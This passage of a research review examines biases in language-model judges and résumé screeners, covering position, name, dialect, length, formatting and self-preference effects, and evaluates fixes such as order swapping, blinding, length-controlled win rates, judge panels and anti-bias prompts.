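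Training data can override the built-in tendency, at least in small models. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) trained eight models to find documents that answer a question. In separate runs, the answers were all at the beginning of the document, all in the middle, all at the end, or spread evenly across the three. All eight models came to favour the position where the answers had been, even those whose initial tendency was the opposite. GPT-2-medium's worst score was 59% below its best after training only on early answers, but 8% below after training on balanced data. Across the models and tests, balancing the data reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%.

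These retrievers searched within documents rather than comparing candidates, but they show that a transformer's design doesn't fix the direction of the bias. In judging, GPT-4's preferred position also changed from one benchmark to another. In Roy and colleagues' lists of four résumés, the models favoured the end but not the start, although the U-shape favours both. Because the network handles a résumé and a model's answer in the same way, its design explains why order can affect verdicts on both, but it does little to explain which candidate benefits.

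### When the judge has little to go on

A cue can matter because the judge gives it a lot of weight, or because nothing else separates the candidates. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these two causes by testing four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, which ranked résumés by their similarity to a job posting. The study changed the name on each shortlisted résumé and counted how many fell off the list.

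Changing the race or gender suggested by the name removed 46% of résumés from a shortlist of five. Averaged over shortlists of 5, 10 and 100, the figure was 31.8% for gender and 31.7% for race. As a control, the researchers replaced names with others of similar frequency from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another's, and this changed the shortlists about as much. Adding ten typos or replacing line breaks with spaces usually had less effect than changing names, but Mistral's model dropped 73% of its top five after the spacing change alone.

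So most of the disturbance came from general instability, and without the control an auditor would have attributed it to race and gender. There was also a demographic effect. Mistral's model dropped 63% of résumés when a man's name became a woman's, and 28% when a woman's became a man's. Instability alone would have produced about equal rates in both directions.

If many résumés score almost the same, a tiny change can move one across the cutoff, which would explain the instability. Real résumés fell off the list about 25% of the time, less often than invented ones. Seshadri and colleagues think this is because the invented résumés were mostly for technology jobs and overlapped more in content. They tested embedding models; chat models that read and compare résumés may be steadier.

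Order, source labels and informal language also swayed judges more when they had less to check, as on the harder JudgeBench, in stories and in student essays.

Weak evidence makes a model's preference for long answers or famous universities decide the outcome more often, but it doesn't create the preference. This makes it different in kind from the other three causes. It also has the most consistent support of the four, both when models judge humans and when they judge other models.

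### Looking for a common mechanism inside a judge

Verdicts alone can't show whether two biases share a mechanism. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a shared mechanism in the judge's internal state. The researchers (a different team from the Xu, Li and Jiang who studied résumé summaries) took model-written answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and gave each answer a favourable and an unfavourable version of seven cues. Seven judges rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in scores from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the original answers an average of 5.84.

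| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | Most rated it highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | "LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 | "Known extremist" | −0.94 |
| Citations | Reference added | +0.02 | "Citation needed" | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
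| Model named as source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

All seven judges penalised unfavourable cues more than they rewarded favourable ones. GPT-4.1, the least affected, took off 0.36 points on average for unfavourable cues and added 0.02 for favourable ones. The wording may explain some of this, since "known extremist" is much stronger than "LGBTQ+ advocate". People compared marked and unmarked answers for four of the cues and rated the two versions as equally good, but they saw both versions together, while the judge saw only one at a time.

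The results only partly fit the weak-evidence account. A small judge should have the least evidence on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, yet the unfavourable reviewers' note caused a smaller drop there (1.38 points) than on everyday common-sense questions (2.46 points).

Xu and colleagues then recorded the judge's internal state just before it gave a score. In Llama 3.1 8B, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. For each answer whose score a cue had changed by at least two points, they subtracted the state without the cue from the state with it. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in these differences. At layer 25, three directions accounted for 71 to 79% of the variation for each cue they analysed, and five accounted for 84 to 89%.

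These directions affected the score. When the researchers added a cue's main direction to the state for an answer without the cue, the scores shifted as if the cue were present. Subtracting it from the state for an answer with the cue closed 52 to 62% of the gap to the original scores, or 45 to 54% on answers they had not used to find the direction. A random direction of the same size moved the scores 6 to 11 times less. The directions also helped predict unfair scores on three held-out benchmarks. Given one answer that the judge would mark down and one that it would score fairly, a simple detector rated the first as more likely to be scored unfairly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

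The most useful result for comparing biases comes from a swap test, in which the researchers tried to produce each bias using the direction of a different one. The table gives the approximate shift in points.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
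| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction worked 2.2 to 2.5 times better than another cue's, and another cue's worked 2.8 to 4.5 times better than a random one, so the biases partly overlap. The comparison is slightly uneven for citations because the 1.62 figure comes from a different layer and a different method of finding the direction.

It's less clear what the overlapping part is. All four cues lower the score, and the test took place at the last layer, where the state feeds directly into the score. The overlap might therefore be only a signal to give a low score, which a bad answer should also trigger. Xu and colleagues reply that, in that case, every direction would work equally well. That rules out a purely general effect, but it leaves open whether the shared part is general. The swap test didn't include a direction taken from answers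 that really were worse, which would have been a good comparison. At layer 25, at least, the marked answers were separate from the unmarked ones regardless of their scores.

The directions were also moderately similar across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For three cues, the similarity was 0.47 to 0.62, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Similar pretraining text or similar later training could produce this.

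All of this evidence comes from models judging model answers. The internal tests used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the swap test used only one of them. "Known extremist" is a crude identity label, so results with it are weak evidence about names that suggest race or gender. No one has run the swap test with names, dialect, order or self-preference, or tested whether a direction found with chatbot answers also affects verdicts on résumés.

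### Each failure and its likely cause

| Failure | Likely cause | Evidence in judging people | Evidence in judging outputs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Pretraining, then corrective training | Name frequency mattered; the race gap later reversed | Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect | Moderate for people, weak for outputs |
| Status and source labels | Associations from pretraining | Reviewing models favoured strong universities | "Expert" and recent dates raised an answer's chances | Good for the effect, weak for the cause |
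| Dialect | Pretraining, left uncorrected | GPT-2 already had the prejudice | Reward models lost accuracy; their preference varied | Moderate for people, mixed for outputs |
| Length | Preference data | Essay scores followed length, but so may quality | Reward models amplified a mild human preference | Strong for outputs, weak for people |
| Formatting | Possibly preference data | None | Five judges preferred markdown | Weak for the cause |
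| Own or machine-written text | Familiarity and recognition | Screeners preferred machine-written summaries | Predictability explained part of family preference | Moderate |
| Order | Transformer design and training data | Models favoured the first or last CV | The lean changed with the model and the task | Good for the effect, weak for its direction |

Weak evidence of quality makes every failure in the table worse. Among the other factors, pretraining contributes to the most failures, both when models judge humans and when they judge other models. But pretraining is a broad category. A stereotype about a dialect and a preference for predictable prose may both come from the same training text and still need different remedies.

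### What a shared cause means for a fix

No study has tested the argument that follows, which is a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose a judge's score is

s = q + Σ bₖcₖ

where q is the item's quality, cₖ is 1 if cue k is present and 0 if it is absent, and bₖ is the weight the judge gives to that cue. Deleting a cue from the input sets one cₖ to zero and leaves every other cue as it was. Changing the judge can alter the weights themselves. If several weights have a common source, they can be written as

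bₖ = g·aₖ + dₖ

where g is the strength of the shared cause, aₖ is how much cue k depends on it, and dₖ is everything specific to that cue. Only a fix that reduces g changes all the weights together.

Take three cues, with g equal to 1 at the start.

| Cue | Shared part (a) | Specific part (d) | Weight (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Famous university | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Name from group A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

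The −0.2 represents earlier corrective training that countered the preference for group A without removing its source. Applicant X has a quality of 7.0 and all three cues, while applicant Y has a quality of 7.4 and none.

| Fix | Padding | University | Name | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Delete the university | 0.60 | – | 0.10 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
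| Halve the shared cause | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Remove the shared cause | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Deleting the university helps, but the weaker applicant still wins because of the other two cues. Removing the shared cause puts the applicants in the right order, but it also turns a small preference for group A names into a preference for group B names that is twice as large. An audit that tested only padding and universities would miss this reversal, so anyone who changes a shared cause has to test every cue again, including those that looked nearly fair before.

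The swap test suggests that real biases have a shared part and a part specific to each cue. Another cue's direction produced about 40 to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, so weakening the shared part would probably leave more than half of each bias in place. This is a rough guess, because the test swapped directions only to create bias, not to remove it.

Weak evidence enters the model in a different place. Suppose the judge perceives only part of each difference in quality, so that the score becomes

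s = w·q + Σ bₖcₖ

with w between 0 and 1. The three cues add 1.1 points in total. If w is 1, Y needs to be more than 1.1 points better than X to win. If w is 0.25, Y needs to be more than 4.4 points better, although the judge's weights on the cues have not changed.

Raising w therefore reduces the influence of every cue, whatever its cause, and can't overcorrect for any of them. Reference solutions helped GPT-4 mark maths answers in much this way. An employer has no reference solution to offer, but could ask for a work sample, which gives the judge more to assess. However, the sample's length, style and perhaps chatbot phrasing can also act as cues.

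## Fixes that change the input or combine verdicts

Most employers, and many developers, use another company's model as their judge and can't retrain it. They can change its input, vary the order of the items it compares, correct its scores afterwards or add more judges. These fixes are fairly cheap, and some remove a bias completely, but each addresses only part of the problem.

### Swapping the order

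To correct for position bias, a developer can ask the judge twice, with the items in opposite orders, and keep the verdict only if the judge picks the same winner both times. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie. A judge that always picks the first item will then produce only ties, so position alone can't decide a winner. This method requires twice as many calls to the judge.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured the effect on five judges. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the reference label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The MT-Bench labels are people's preferences. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other looks more appealing.

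| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping helped a little on MT-Bench, though only Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it hurt every judge on LLMBar. Ties probably explain much of this. People declared a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while every judge except Claude did so on only 3 to 4%. Swapping raised those judges' tie rates to 13 to 21%, closer to the human rate. Claude already declared ties as often as people did, and it gained almost nothing.

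On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong. With swapping, only pairs that the judge gets right in both orders count as correct. There can't be more of those than pairs it gets right in one order, so swapping can't raise the score, apart from chance differences between runs. Whether this is a real loss depends on whether the ties can be discarded. A developer collecting training data can discard them, but an employer with one interview slot still has to choose someone.

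Ties can use up most of the data when a judge has a strong position bias. Awuni and colleagues found that their four judges named different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, and that Gemma did so on 78.8%. Random wavering can't explain Gemma's figure. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If it ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability q, it contradicts itself with probability

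q² + (1 − q)²

which reaches 78.8% when q is about 0.88. At two calls per pair, a developer would pay for more than nine calls to get each verdict that Gemma didn't reverse.

The discarded pairs may also contain other preferences, good and bad. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by 6.7 points across all pairs, and by 21.1 points among pairs with the same winner in both orders. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the larger number as a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and some judges contribute far more of them than others. Still, swapping the answer order can make family preference look smaller just by turning verdicts into ties. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, describes the rule as one that "filters rather than resolves" the instability.

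Repeating the question in the same order is no substitute for swapping the order. One judge in the image study, Qwen3.5, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on an identical repeat and 60.9% after a swap. A majority vote over three identical requests would mostly have reproduced its position bias. Norman and colleagues found the same combination of high repeatability and strong position bias in two text judges. They recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge whose repeatability is above 0.95.

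In hiring, researchers have mostly reversed the order of CVs to measure position bias, not to choose candidates. The 22 models that Rozado tested chose the CV listed first 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5%. A model that prefers the same candidate in both orders chooses each position once, so the 27-point gap means that the models chose whichever CV was listed first both times on at least 27% of pairs. An employer who tried both orders with such closely matched candidates would get a tie on at least 27% of pairs.

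A list of n candidates has n! possible orders, so three candidates have 6 and four have 24. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) ran all six orders of three candidates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chance of choosing a given candidate changed markedly with the order. Few employers could test every order of a normal number of applications.

| Candidates | Every order | Rotations | Every pair, both ways |
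|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 90 |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | 15 | 210 |

Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each candidate in each position once, which cancels a simple preference for one position. But B comes right after A in three of these four orders, so a judge that rates people by contrast with the previous résumé would still treat B differently. Du and Liu used a similar shortcut to test their lists of 15, because trying every order was impractical.

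Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for cues other than position. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it passes the test.

### Hiding names and model identities

Blinding removes a cue, such as a name or the label "human expert", before the judge sees it, so the cue can't affect the verdict. It is the surest fix for a cue that has its own field. The replacement can become a cue too, since Rozado's models slightly preferred "Candidate A" to "Candidate B". In a separate report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) writes that masking demographic details can help, but that monitoring each group's results is still essential.

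Monitoring matters because the rest of the document may reveal the missing information. Chen and Xiao tested this with their 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés stated no ethnic background, and all listed English as the only language, because earlier work had attributed most of this leakage to applicants' declared languages. Only the activities and interests section differed. It suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through cues of three strengths: explicit, community-related and subtle.

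Nine open-weight models each read one résumé at a time, without a job description, and either named a background or said they couldn't tell. They identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but accuracy with subtle cues ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. Models tended to name a group even when the cues were subtle, so a screener that relies on such cues may get an applicant's background wrong.

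Deleting fields from a résumé leaves information about the candidate's background available, but Chen and Xiao didn't show that models discriminate with it. They asked the models to guess the background, which a screener normally doesn't do, and found no clear effect of background on the scores the same résumés received. Their test had limited power to find an effect because most models shortlisted everybody.

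An employer could delete the whole activities section, but this may remove relevant experience, such as running a volunteer group, and the information also leaks from other places. Chen and Xiao point out that software can delete a name or a language by rule but has to remove descriptive sentences as a block.

Blinding has the same limit when models judge outputs. In the medical study, hiding the models' names barely changed their preference for their own answers. For the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study, text from their own model family was also more predictable, and removing names doesn't affect that.

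### Why rewriting is a poor blindfold

Dialect and a model's style are part of the text itself, not a separate field that can be deleted, so removing either means rewriting the text. A careless edit can change the meaning, for example by replacing the habitual "be" of African American English with "am". Hiding a model's style would mean changing its word choice, the order of its points and how it opens and closes an answer.

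A language model could do the rewriting cheaply, but it would introduce its own biases. Models interpret African American English slightly less accurately than standard English, so rewrites of its speakers' applications would probably contain more errors. The new text would also have the model's style. If the employer rewrote only the applications that seemed non-standard, screeners' preference for machine-polished prose might give those applicants an advantage over people who wrote plain standard English. Rewriting every application would avoid this advantage, but each would then depend on what one model kept, dropped or improved.

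Rewriting chatbot answers could remove what the judge is supposed to assess, because clear writing is part of a good answer and a strong rewriter might repair a weak explanation. These predictions are based on the earlier results on dialect and résumés, not on a test of rewriting.

Formatting is easier to remove because a program can strip headings, bullets and bold type without changing the words. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, though the study didn't test this. Stripping the formatting also makes tables and lists of steps harder to follow.

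### Subtracting the effect of length

Length can't be hidden from a judge that reads the whole text, but a developer can try to estimate its effect on the verdict and subtract it. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the win rate is the average probability it assigns to the chatbot's answer being better.

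Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d) + I)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. M is the difference in overall quality between the chatbot and the baseline, and I accounts for instructions that suit one of them better. d is the difference in length, in standard deviations, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that chatbot. Because tanh flattens out, one standard deviation of extra length counts as 0.76 and three count as 0.995. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

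In an invented example for one instruction, the chatbot is somewhat worse than the baseline (M = −0.4), the instruction favours neither (I = 0), the length effect is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer.

- With the length term: logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76) = logistic(0.21) ≈ 0.55
- With the length term at zero: logistic(−0.4) ≈ 0.40

The chatbot seemed to be winning, but only because it wrote more.

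Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling chatbots to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible. A measure of quality shouldn't change much with such an instruction.

| Chatbot | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
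| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The adjustment almost removed the effect for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 could still gain by writing more. Some of the remaining effect may be fair, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That is a large increase for a correlation already so close to 1, but it could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

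Developers can game the length-controlled win rate too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the good ones at about the baseline's length. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted many wins at equal length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length effects in the fit reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times 3.7%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved one chatbot's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

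### What the comparisons can't reveal

The regression can subtract only what it attributes to length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this attribution can rest entirely on an assumption. Suppose a judge's verdicts depend on each answer's quality θ plus a bonus c if the answer is elaborate. If the judge treats an elaborate answer as 1 point better than a plain one, it may really be 1 point better with no bias, or the two may be equally good with a bonus of 1. Both explanations predict the same result in every comparison between any answers, so more data can't show which is right. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted exactly equally well.

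Position doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear first and then second. AlpacaEval partly avoids it by giving each chatbot one quality term for all 805 instructions, then estimating the effect of length from how the chatbot's answers vary in length between instructions. But this still assumes that a chatbot's longer answers aren't better for some other reason.

When quality and elaboration were unrelated, the correction worked well on cheap judges. For five of them, the share of the five best answers that the ranking found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. The correction made almost no difference for the strongest judges, which had little bias to correct, and it lowered the share from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias. It also made the ranking worse on two datasets where longer text tended to be better. The correction began to do harm when the correlation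 between quality and the cue reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a developer either test whether the correction helps on ten or more answers with trusted scores, or show the judge the same content at two lengths (a paired audit). The choice of cue also matters. GPT-4o-mini always preferred elaborated answers but marked down obvious filler, so a correction based on word count would have missed much of what influenced its verdicts.

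### Essays and protected groups

Setting the length term to zero for student essays would estimate the score each student would have received for an essay of average length. A student who wrote twice as much because she had twice as many arguments would lose credit for them. In the ASAP essays, human scores correlated with length at 0.71. If those scores are a fair measure of quality, this correlation is above the range in which Xu, Zeng and colleagues found the turning point, so the correction would probably do harm. The ELLIPSE scores, mostly for grammar and vocabulary, correlated with length at only 0.18, so the correction might help there. The turning points come from ranking chatbot answers, so they are only a rough guide for essays.

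The same regression could include an applicant's race or sex. This bias would be easier to measure than length bias, because an auditor can put different names on the same résumé. But correcting for it would mean adding or subtracting points according to the applicant's group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a screener's score could well count as such a test. The adjustment would also need frequent checking, because the measured name gaps are small and change direction between models. Deleting the name removes the same direct effect without treating anyone differently.

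A length correction could affect groups too. If applicants from one country write shorter cover letters by convention, adjusting for length might treat them more fairly, but could also reward people who had less to say. The regression can't separate these cases without an independent measure of the applicants' quality.

### When panels cancel errors

A panel has several judges vote on the same item. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

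0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. Now suppose that on 40% of items all the judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, and that they vote independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.4. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which the judges vote independently but each picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time.

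| | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, independent errors | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Right, errors correlated at 0.4 | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Picks the longer of two equal answers | 60% | 65% | 73% |

A panel helps less when its judges make correlated errors. A bias that all the judges share is worse, because voting strengthens it. For example, if every judge tends to prefer longer answers, voting reduces the random variation that sometimes lets a shorter answer win.

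Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation in nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation:

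k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many such judges a developer added, the result could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, but it would have been right on about 94% if the judges had voted independently with the same individual error rates. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. A developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice when there are no labels. Weighting the votes hardly helped, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

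When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The main task, judging sentence pairs, is harder than most judging because many of the pairs are ambiguous even to people. But on RewardBench, the models' combined verdicts were still equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes, and choosing one model per developer didn't increase the equivalent number of votes on the sentence task.

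Kohli measured errors of every kind, not just bias. The evidence for shared biases comes from the audits of single cues, in which 21 of Rozado's 22 models favoured the first CV and all five of Soumik's judges favoured markdown. Contreras notes that panels, agreement between judges and order reversal can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In Contreras's study, models that described themselves as responsive to users got higher responsiveness ratings from a panel of models from three companies (a correlation of 0.53), but hardly any higher from people (0.18). The panel and the models it rates may therefore have similar standards for a good answer, although the difference between the correlations is only just significant.

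Panels work better when the judges' biases favour different answers. A Qwen judge favours Qwen's answers and a Llama judge favours Llama's, so a balanced panel has one judge that favours each family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the balance to give one family an advantage altered 18.5% of outcomes. A chatbot from a family with no judge on the panel would still be at a disadvantage.

A panel that included small models reduced résumé screeners' preference for their own summaries, but two coin tosses would have produced much of the same reduction. If every large model prefers machine-polished prose, replacing the small models with larger, better ones could bring the preference back.

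### Combining the fixes

Soumik also tested a combined method in which the judge scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. The table compares this method with a plain prompt on agreement with people and preference for the longer answer in the 50 pairs that included an expanded version.

| Judge | Agreement, plain | Agreement, combined | Length preference, plain | Length preference, combined |
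|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash, and both gains remained significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Llama's 4.5-point gain did not, and the changes for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be due to chance. Flash ended up with the highest agreement of any judge and cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict.

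Different parts of the combination helped different judges. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's score by about 7 points, while swapping alone raised Flash's by nearly 5. On LLMBar, where swapping can only lower the score, the full combination cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Claude scored highest there, at 87%, with reasoning alone. A developer therefore has to choose the fix for each judge and task.

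Agreement with people can be a misleading test of a judge. The length columns show that the preference for longer answers rose in the four judges whose agreement rose, and fell only in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose agreement fell slightly. With 50 pairs per judge, much of this may be noise. But people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, so a judge can agree with them more often by also favouring longer answers.

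The same would happen in hiring if an employer chose the screener that agreed most often with past recruiters. If those recruiters favoured White-sounding names, as the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment did, the screener would too.

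## Fixes that change the judge

An employer or developer can try to change the judge by warning it about a bias, having it reason in writing, editing its internal state or training it further. Swapping, blinding and voting leave the judge unchanged. Researchers have rarely tried the same fix on both people's documents and models' answers.

### Warnings and second looks

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the prompt described a bias and warned the judge about it before the judge chose an answer. In the second, the judge gave a verdict, critiqued whether the bias had influenced that verdict, and decided again. The study covered seven biases with 500 items each. For three of them, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote wrong answers to include fake citations, a confident tone or professional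 formatting.

The table shows the change from an ordinary prompt, in percentage points. The position row measures how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and the other rows measure accuracy.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6: warning | Second look | GPT-oss-120b: warning | Second look | Gemma 4 26B: warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.2 | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +15.2 |
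| Position | −1.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 | −1.8 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| Claimed majority | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +4.4 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| Emotional tone | +4.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| Fake citations | +11.8 | +5.6 | +11.6 | +11.2 | +23.8 | +14.6 |
| Confident tone | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +4.4 |

The second look helped in 20 of the 21 cases. The warning helped in 13 and made seven slightly worse, including formatting in all three judges, though changes of a point or two could be due to chance. The warning worked best against fake citations. Claude made 106 mistakes on that test with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and the second look corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude typically noticed that the citation was fake but still called its verdict unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question.

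These gains may overstate how much fairer the judges became. In Yin and colleagues' tests, every cue except position always favoured the wrong answer, so a judge that became suspicious of citations or long answers would also have scored higher. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing citations on the better answer.

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a separate model to critique the judge. This detector reads the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the verdict is classified as biased, the judge reads the analysis and evaluates the answers again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a limit. The researchers trained detectors of several sizes on about 1,670 analyses written by a larger reasoning model, covering bias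 from answer length, answer position, claims of majority support and emotional tone.

The version with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5 points on average. The gains were largest on the length test, which paired a bare correct number with a fully worked wrong solution. GPT-4o improved from 71.6% to 91.2% on that test, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 20.2% to 92.0%. On the test with a claimed majority, GPT-4o improved only from 51.8% to 58.8%.

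Llama's gain is too large to come from removing a bias alone. Llama was right on both the ordinary and the length-biased version of a question only 44.0% of the time. If it was right on 92.0% of the biased versions, it was right on at most 100 − 92 + 44 = 52% of the ordinary ones. Removing the bias should only have restored its ordinary accuracy, so the detector was probably doing some of the judging itself. The detector also did well on a set in which the longer answer was always correct, so it wasn't just favouring short answers.

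The detector worked less well on Yin and colleagues' newer judges. Although its training covered position bias, it made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector also lowered five of the nine results on the three new biases.

### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

None of these tests involved job applicants. Earlier hiring studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most race and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reproduced this result and then showed that the instruction easily fails.

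In one study, researchers gave models real information technology résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple test, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer's prompt might well contain: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same anti-bias instructions no longer worked. With Meta's details in the prompt, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Across all the tests,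 the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for a single instruction.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Most later models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured the same groups, but by much less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but when they deleted phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", the gaps stayed about the same size.

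It is unclear why the context matters so much. A top-10% rule may put more applicants near the cutoff, where a small preference can change the decision, but a description of company culture has no such obvious effect. The reported averages all include an anti-bias instruction, so they don't show whether the instruction reduced the gaps.

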